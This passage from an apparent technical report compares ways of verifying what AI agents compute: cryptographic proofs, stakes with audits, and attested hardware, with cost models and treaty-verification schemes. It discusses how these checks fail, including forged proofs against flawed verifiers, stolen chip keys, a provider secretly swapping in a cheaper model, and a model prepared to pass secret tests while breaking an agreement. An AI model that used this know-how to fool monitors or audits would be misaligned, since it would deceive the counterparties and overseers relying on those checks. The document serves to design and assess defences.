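Hash-based systems rely on an assumption about error-correcting codes. The prover encodes its lists with a Reed–Solomon code, and the verifier checks random places to see whether the encoding is correct or close to it. To save work, the verifier checks a random combination of many lists. A proximity gap guarantees that if one of the lists is far from correctly encoded, the combination almost always is too.

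The number of places to check depends on what share of wrong places this guarantee covers. For a code that doubles a list's length, mathematicians have proved the guarantee when up to about 29 per cent of the places (1 − √½) are wrong. Many designers assumed that it held up to nearly 50 per cent. If half the places are wrong, each check misses with probability 0.5, and 128 checks reduce the chance that they all miss to 2^−128. If 29 per cent are wrong, each check misses with probability 0.71, and it takes 256 checks to reach the same chance.

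In November 2025 several papers showed that the assumption is too strong. In one of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, Crites and Stewart (2025) disproved versions of the assumption that several widely used proof systems rely on. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) later gave a simpler counterexample in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*.

The damage was modest. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimates that moving to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved increases proof sizes and checking times by at most 2 to 3 per cent. Moving back to the proved range roughly doubles both, in line with the numbers above. The prover's work hardly changes in either case, so the proving costs reported earlier would stay about the same.

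The Ethereum Foundation (August 2026) wrote that nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on proximity gaps, and that these SNARKs fully reach their 128-bit security target only if conjectures that are still unproven are true. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out what mathematicians would have to prove.

Another weakness of the proved bounds is that the error they allow grows with the length of the encoded list. For a list of 2^30 entries and a field of 2^124 elements, the error bound is about 2^−94. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) describes a different way of mixing the lists that reduces this to about 2^−124.

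### The statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming would not remove them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

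The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so it is unknown whether these findings affect SNARKs. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. It also compares two US government notices of 2 December. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency alone described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

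The statement is slightly more reassuring about hash-based proofs. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards relies only on ordinary hash functions, so a weakness in those functions would probably have affected that standard. But many SNARKs use newer hash functions, designed to need few equations, which the NIST standards don't cover.

### One lost case or all of them

If an agent knows about a flaw in a proof system's verifier, every false bid it submits passes until somebody repairs the flaw. With audits, an agent that gets away with one false bid faces the same odds on the next. At an audit rate of 10 per cent, an agent that falsifies 50 bids has a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping every audit.

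Audits and proofs also leave different evidence. An auditor who becomes suspicious a year later can rerun M on the recorded order book. Anyone can do the same for a proved bid if M is an open model. But if the owner keeps M secret and the proof hides everything except the bid, a forged proof looks just like an honest one, as in Orchard.

A single flaw can also make an optimistic system fail everywhere at once. The flaw may be a software bug, like the one in a relay that allowed the MEV-Boost exploit, or a gap in the audit method. For example, TOPLOC would fail to flag any reply that a small model wrote and the promised model then processed once.

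### Checking the checker

Developers can prove in a language such as Lean that a circuit's equations allow only correct results. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports that consultants did this for the whole Orchard circuit after the Orchard bug. They found no flaw that affected the deployed system. However, they and their AI tools had translated the circuit into Lean by hand, and nothing mechanically ties the translation to the running code.

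According to the audit, one component of the original code gives unsound results for empty messages. The AI-written translation required messages to be non-empty, which made the proof possible but hid the flaw. The flaw doesn't affect Orchard, which never uses empty messages, but it could affect another program that does.

SP1 Hypercube proves that a simple processor ran a program correctly. Its developers had announced machine-checked proofs for 62 of the processor's instructions, but Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found that only 51 had complete and correct proofs. One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, a contradiction from which the proof assistant Lean can derive anything. Others compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. The checked theorems also assumed that the handling of memory and some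 lookup tables were correct.

A system can also have a verified circuit but faulty code elsewhere. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) reports a Fiat–Shamir bug in such a system that let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input.

Testing can cover more of the software than these proofs do. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that runs the same program through many proof systems and a reference simulator and reports where their results differ.

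### A second system and a limit on losses

A counterparty could demand proofs from two independent systems, preferably one based on elliptic curves and one on hash functions. If each system had a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a cheat could exploit, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of both being flawed would be 1 in 10,000. But the six systems with the same Fiat–Shamir mistake suggest that flaws are often related. The owner also has to pay for two proofs, and a fault in either prover can block an honest bid.

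Chaliasos and colleagues mention that some blockchain projects accept proofs only from approved provers while their software is new. This doesn't help the trading agent's counterparties, because they would have to approve the agent's owner, whom they don't trust.

A cap on withdrawals limits the loss even if nobody notices the flaw. Zcash never lets more money leave Orchard than has entered it, so counterfeit coins could not have inflated the currency as a whole. Honest users of Orchard would still have lost money. If they had deposited 100 coins and a cheat had withdrawn 20 counterfeit ones, they could have withdrawn only 80.

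The smart contract that holds the trading agent's funds could limit payments to $10,000 a day, so that a broken verifier would cost at most that much for each day it went unnoticed. Delaying payments also helps when fraud is visible. At FoomCash, attackers repeated the same forged withdrawal, and a day's wait before each payment would have given the developers time to stop them. A delay would have achieved little in Orchard, where no fraud was visible.

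Someone also has to be able to replace a broken verifier, and that power can undermine the commitment. An owner who can replace the verifier at any moment can install one that accepts everything. A mandatory waiting period gives counterparties time to leave before a change takes effect, but it also leaves a known flaw open for longer. To avoid that, the contract can let a separate party pause payments immediately but not change the verifier.

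## Choosing a method for a given commitment

Attested hardware is a third way to show what a machine ran, besides proofs and stakes. A chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and the verifier checks the signature and trusts the chip's maker for the rest. This takes far less computation than a SNARK and needs no stake, but it fails in different ways from both.

### What the chip signs

The chip encrypts a protected program's memory, so even the person operating the machine can't read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips protect a program together. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A customer can compare this hash with the approved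 program's before sending any data.

The signature made at the start identifies the program but doesn't cover any particular reply. Chan and colleagues therefore have the hardware sign a hash of each request, a hash of the reply, and a number that the program uses only once, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new. The signed data don't include a fingerprint of the weights, so Chan and colleagues rely on the program's hash to identify the model. This works only if the program contains the right fingerprint and refuses to load any other weights.

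For the trading agent, such a signature covers the same two links as a SNARK, the model and the computation. It works with the ordinary floating-point model and hides the weights from the machine's operator. It doesn't show that the order book was genuine or that the owner made no other bids.

### How much slower the model runs

Measurements of the overhead range from less than 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

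| Chip | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Tuned software | under 1% |
| Four B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | The same model | about 3% |
| One B200 | Standard software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 18% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 21% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), in which Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym compared protected and unprotected servers on Google Cloud. These H100 figures are for the extra GPU time per token. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token on the protected servers.

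Software explains much of the range on the B200. With protection on, each instruction from the processor to the graphics chip passes through an encrypted channel, which takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test by Asad and Grunseid, generating one token took 181 separate instructions, and protection raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the instructions and replayed them as a single one, protection raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The H100 study did not trace the cause of its slowdown.

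*EnclaveX* (2026) tested Nvidia's H200 and found that the overhead was high for small batches and short inputs, and shrank as both grew. A trading agent that sends one short request at a time will therefore have a high overhead unless its owner tunes the software. Even a 40 per cent overhead is small compared with a proof that takes 10 or 1,000 times as much computation as the inference.

### When the cheat has the machine

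In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the keys behind these signatures. Both require physical access to the server. The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a statement that an approved program ran when it didn't. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also undermines Nvidia's protection, because the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection.

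AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that it plans no countermeasures. Intel takes the same position, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

This matters more for commitments than for ordinary cloud services. A hospital that rents a protected server mainly fears the provider's staff and other customers, few of whom could attach equipment to the machine unnoticed. The trading agent's counterparties fear the agent's owner, who may keep the machine in their own office. The owner can also reuse a stolen key for any number of results. If each altered bid gains $2, 500 of them cover $1,000 worth of equipment.

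The owner can answer this worry by renting a machine in a large data centre, where guards keep the owner away from the hardware. But then the signature has to show where the machine is. The essay explains that a standard signature from an Intel-based server at Google Cloud looked just like one from a machine in a private laboratory, because Google added no signature of its own. Amazon signs the whole statement itself, so its customers have to trust Amazon. Intel has published a scheme that would let any data centre sign for the chips in its custody, but Intel had not released the tools when the essay appeared.

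Running the same model in several data centres makes a false result easier to detect, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a difference. But it also puts the model's weights at greater risk, since any operator that holds them could leak them.

### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Optimistic TEE-Rollups, a design by Chan and colleagues, lets users act on a signed reply before the challenge window closes. The program runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design also selects some batches of replies at random, and the provider must produce a proof (a SNARK) for one reply from each selected batch or lose its stake.

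If someone steals the chip's key, its signatures become worthless, but the disputes and the random proofs still work. The rate of random proofs can rise with the value of a decision. Chan and colleagues suggest no proofs for a query worth 1 cent and a proof for every automated trade worth $1,000.

They put the cost at 7 cents per query, compared with 6 cents for a purely optimistic method and $45 for a proof each time. These are simulated fees for using Ethereum directly. The 7 cents covers publishing data (5 cents) and checking the chip's signature (2 cents), but not the random proofs. At their price for checking a proof, proving one reply in 100 would add 45 cents per query. Proving one reply from one batch in 100 costs less, but with 50 replies per batch, the provider proves only one reply in 5,000. Cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum would remove most of this cost. At the fees reported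 for VeriLLM, checking the same proof would cost less than a cent.

Secrecy makes disputes harder. Users encrypt their requests so that only the protected program can read them, so only the user who sent a request can rerun the model on it to check the result. But the trading agent's owner is both the provider and the user, so if the order book that M received is secret, no one else can check the bid and dispute it.

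### A simple cost model

The following cost model is original and leaves out a great deal, but it shows roughly where proofs become cheaper than stakes. The symbols m, c, α, S and Δ mean the same as before. Three others are needed:

- K is the cost of running the inference once.
- r is now the yearly return that the stake could have earned elsewhere.
- τ is the time the stake stays locked up, in years.

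A proof costs mK, and checking by rerunning the model costs cK per decision on average. By the one-round deterrence condition, the smallest sufficient stake is S = Δ/(cα). Locking it up costs rτS. The two methods therefore cost

proof: mK

optimistic check: cK + rτΔ/(cα).

The cost of a stake grows in proportion to the gain Δ, but the cost of a proof doesn't depend on it, so the proof is cheaper when Δ is large enough.

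Suppose an inference costs 1 cent, capital earns 5 per cent a year, the stake stays locked up for a week, a cheat loses all of it, and someone rechecks every result. Then rτ = 0.05 × 7/365 = 0.00096, so a stake of $1,000 costs 96 cents. The two methods cost the same when

mK = K + 0.00096Δ, or Δ = (m − 1)K/0.00096.

If m is 10,000, this gives 99.99/0.00096, or about $104,000. If m is 100, it gives 0.99/0.00096, or about $1,030. The next table adds other overheads and a shorter lock-up.

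| Proving overhead m | Cost of a proof | Break-even gain, one-week lock-up | Break-even gain, one-day lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.10 | $94 | $660 |
| 100 | $1 | $1,030 | $7,200 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $10,400 | $73,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $104,000 | $730,000 |

Rechecking every result may look wasteful, but for most of these gains it is the cheapest way to use a stake. Rarer checks need a larger stake, which costs more to lock up. The total is lowest when

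c = √(rτΔ/(αK)).

For a gain of $1, the best audit rate is 31 per cent, and the optimistic check costs 0.6 cents instead of 1.1 cents. The best rate rises to 100 per cent at a gain of about $10 and stays there for larger gains. Becker's preference for rare checks and heavy penalties rests on the assumption that a fine costs nothing until someone has to pay it, but a stake costs money the whole time it is locked up.

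The fastest prover of 2026 greatly lowers the break-even gain. At Attestable's reported speed, proving a 500-token reply from a 31-billion-parameter model costs about 0.8 cents, and rerunning the model on a busy server costs about 0.04 cents. The difference of roughly 0.75 cents would pay for locking up only $8 for a week, so a proof is cheaper than a stake for any single decision in which the agent could gain more than $8.

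### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't account for delay, so a bid that arrives nine seconds late because the agent had to finish a proof counts the same as one that arrives on time. It also leaves out the risk the other side takes by acting before the challenge window closes. The stake only has to match what the agent gains by cheating, and the victim may lose much more. If a false bid gains the agent $1,000 and costs the exchange $50,000, a stake of $1,000 deters the agent but would hardly compensate the exchange if the agent cheated anyway.

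One stake can back many decisions. Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider answers between 10,000 and a million queries before it leaves. If 1,000 decisions safely share a stake, the lock-up cost per decision falls to a thousandth, and the break-even gain at m = 100 rises from $1,030 to about $1 million. Sharing is safe only if someone catches the first false result and freezes the stake before the agent can cheat again. If the agent can cheat on all 1,000 decisions before the stake is frozen, it needs a stake 1,000 times as large, and sharing saves nothing.

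Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent knows of a flaw in the proof system. The expected loss on a $1 million decision is then $100, which equals the cost of the proof at m = 10,000. Optimistic checks can fail too, and an honest watcher may demand more than K, the cost of rerunning the model.

A penalty requires assets to seize, and an agent with $100 can't lock up $104,000 at any interest rate. An agent that can borrow may have to pay more than 5 per cent interest. At 20 per cent, every break-even gain in the table falls to a quarter of the value shown.

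The model also leaves out attested hardware, which would be cheaper than proofs in almost every case because it adds between 0.01 and 0.4 cents to a 1-cent inference. But the choice depends on who can access the machine and how much they could gain by attacking it, which overhead figures don't measure.

### Millions of cheap queries

Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day using the promised model, at 0.1 cents each, or $1,000 a day. A cheaper model would save a quarter of that. If proving a reply costs 100 times as much as running the model, proving every reply would cost $100,000 a day. At 10 times as much, it would still cost $10,000 a day.

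Rerunning 3,000 randomly chosen requests a day costs $3. Even if each check has only a 1 per cent chance of catching a false reply, a provider that always uses the cheaper model would get about 30 flags on the first day, far more than rounding errors would cause for an honest provider. Cheating for a whole week would save it at most $1,750, and locking up a stake of that size costs about $1.70 a week.

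A provider that keeps its weights secret could prove the sample instead, as Guo and colleagues suggest. If each proof costs 100 times as much as the original computation, 3,000 proofs a day cost $300, or 30 per cent of this provider's running costs.

Alternatively, the provider could run everything on attested hardware. This would add 1 to 21 per cent in overhead, or $10 to $210 a day, and would also keep users' requests private. Guo and colleagues object that only some Nvidia chips have this protection, so companies that use Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would have to redesign their systems. Attested hardware is probably the simplest choice for a company that already rents suitable Nvidia chips in a large data centre. The gain from any one false reply is tiny, and an employee who tampered with a server would risk losing their job to save the company a few hundred dollars a day.

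### One large auction

Suppose an auctioneer promises to use a small scoring model to pick the winner of a licence, but could earn $10 million by fixing the result. The model is about the size of GPT-2 and processes 64 tokens for each of 50 bids.

At the zkGPT speed that Sanjaya and colleagues measured, proving one score takes two and a half minutes and costs 41 cents, so proving all 50 costs about $20. Deterring the auctioneer with a stake instead would require at least $10 million, even if someone were certain to check, and locking up that much for a week would cost about $9,600. If the chance of a check were one in 100, the stake would have to be $1 billion.

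The proof is clearly better than the stake, but the auctioneer may need neither. It could publish the model's fingerprint before the auction and the model itself afterwards. The losing bidders, who have a strong incentive to check the result, would then rerun the model on their own computers. If the licence is transferred only after they finish, they can get a false result overturned before the auctioneer gains anything. The auctioneer needs a proof only if the model must stay secret or the sale must close before the bidders can finish checking.

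In either case, the bidders must make sure that their bids went into the calculation. Otherwise the auctioneer could leave out the best bid, run the model correctly on the others and attach a valid proof. To guard against this, each bidder can submit a hash of the bid before the deadline, and the auctioneer can publish the list of hashes.

### An agreement between states or laboratories

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) considers agreements between rival states and between companies. A state might promise that its civilian data centres do no military work, or that it is not building superintelligence. Nobody can seize a stake from a great power, so S is zero and no audit rate satisfies the deterrence condition. Each side also wants to keep its weights, data and code secret.

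Detection can still deter cheating, because the other side can respond by leaving the agreement. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section once a year. A secret defector earns 5 a year instead of 3 until the other state finds out. After that, both defect and earn 1 instead of 3. The defector therefore gains 2 a year for n years and then loses 2 a year from then on. If each state values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, defecting doesn't pay as long as

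δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, this holds if detection takes no more than six years. But the calculation assumes the later years still matter. Harack mentions that superintelligence might give one state a decisive and permanent military advantage. A state that expected such an advantage would have little to fear from the end of the agreement, so the other side would have to detect a breach before the work was finished.

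Methods for checking without revealing secrets already exist on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks attested hardware is probably good enough for such checks on commercial models.

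Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are a poor basis for agreements between great powers, since their designers never meant them to withstand states. The 2025 attacks require physical possession of the hardware, which a state has in its own data centres. States also have legal power over companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a government could order a cloud provider to tamper with the systems around a protected program, and perhaps order a chip maker to hand over its keys, though the essay calls the second possibility speculative. Still, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have to rely on chips whose makers must obey US courts.

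For these cases, Harack proposes combining hash commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee:

1. A state runs its computations in its own data centres, on hardware that produces commitments to them which the other state can trust.
2. Later, it brings the data behind those commitments to the neutral data centre.
3. Software there checks that the data match the commitments.
4. The other state's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

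The tests may have to stay secret too. A test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A state that knew the questions beforehand could also prepare a model to pass them while breaking the agreement in other ways.

This scheme is an audit, so it doesn't require a SNARK that can cover a huge model or a long training run. Its weak point is activity through other channels, which is also what the trading agent's counterparties find hardest to check. Commitments from known data centres, however many, give no information about a secret one. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

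Agreements between laboratories are easier to enforce. A company has assets that a contract can put at risk, and attested hardware in a third party's data centre may protect its weights well enough for an auditor's code to examine them. The companies could deposit money with that third party and agree that any company that fails or refuses an inspection forfeits its deposit.

### Conditions for each method

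The three cases differ in ways that people can usually establish before they choose a method.

| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| Model size | Complete proofs are available up to about 30 billion parameters. Larger models need reruns, partial proofs or attested hardware. |
| Value per decision | Below about $10, occasional checks are cheapest. Above the break-even gain, a proof costs less than a stake. |
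| Reversibility | If the parties can cancel the result, they can check it afterwards. If they can't, they should check before acting or limit the amount. |
| Tolerable delay | Within a second, only a chip's signature or a stake is possible. A proof takes seconds to minutes, and a challenge window often takes a week. |
| Secrecy | Secret weights require zero-knowledge proofs, attested hardware or an auditor whom the owner trusts. |
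| A party with assets | Without an identifiable party that has something to lose, stakes and contracts don't work. |

No method works well for some commitments. If a very large model has to make an irreversible decision worth millions within a second, a proof would come too late, few agents could afford the stake, and the chip's key would be worth stealing. The parties then have to change the commitment, for example by using a smaller model, splitting the decision into smaller ones, or holding the payment until someone has checked the decision.

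The trading agent falls in between. Its 31-billion-parameter model is small enough for cryptographic proof, but its bids can't be delayed nine seconds. The exchange could accept each bid immediately and make the owner forfeit $2,000 unless a valid proof arrives within a minute. The lock-up would then last a minute instead of a week and cost about 0.02 cents, so the main cost would be the 0.8 cents for the proof. The exchange's software could enforce the deadline without any watchers. This arrangement would deter any false bid that gains less than $2,000, provided that the owner has a separate stake for every bid still awaiting its proof. For larger bids, the exchange could require the proof first.

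### Tiers in a standard for software agents

Some developers have already built a choice of methods into their designs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for agents that deal with strangers through Ethereum, call for "security proportional to value at risk". Their examples run from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. The standard provides three public registries:

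- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a description of its services.
- The reputation registry records feedback from clients.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work.

The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets a validator rerun the task with a stake behind its answer, check a SNARK of the model's computation, or check a statement from attested hardware. The validator responds with a score from 0 to 100 and can respond more than once, so it could approve a result provisionally after checking the chip's signature and confirm it when the challenge window closes, much as in Optimistic TEE-Rollups.

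The standard doesn't set the value at which an agent should move from one method to the next, and it leaves validator payments and slashing to each validation service. The agent's owner files the request and names the validator, so an owner could choose a friendly validator or request checks only on honest work. A counterparty therefore has to decide beforehand which validators it accepts and refuse results without their approval.

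According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), the identity and reputation registries were running on Ethereum and several other blockchains in April 2026, but the validation registry existed only on test networks because a working group was still finishing the part for attested hardware. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry outside test networks by 13 May.

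Agents on these networks therefore had to rely on reputation. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found that reputation was almost useless.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
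| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid review once those were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a reachable service. Review scores were not comparable with one another, and few reviews pointed to a verifiable transaction. Reputation may be enough for a pizza order, where the customer has little to lose, but these records would not support a large promise made without a stake.

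### What is in use and what is still research

Attested hardware is the easiest method to buy. The H100 tests used an ordinary Google Cloud service, and Microsoft and Amazon also sell protected or isolated machines. Shang and colleagues describe EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn as deployed systems that use stakes with random checks for language models. Optimistic TEE-Rollups exist only in simulations.

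The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on the harder combinations through its Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50 million for tools that let AI agents negotiate and make binding agreements on people's behalf. Among current methods, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) recommends secure hardware for low-value interactions or as one layer of defence among several. For high-value interactions, it recommends cryptography if the computation is light or the parties can tolerate a high overhead.

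The auction fits ARIA's rule, and so do the cheap queries if the provider uses attested hardware. The rule doesn't cover urgent, valuable decisions by a large model. It also compares only hardware and cryptography, although a stake can back some decisions that would take too long to prove.

ARIA plans to test agents in the Arena, a physical space in the UK where they will run businesses in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. ARIA will award the best teams several million pounds in prizes. The deadline for proposals for tools and basic research was 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
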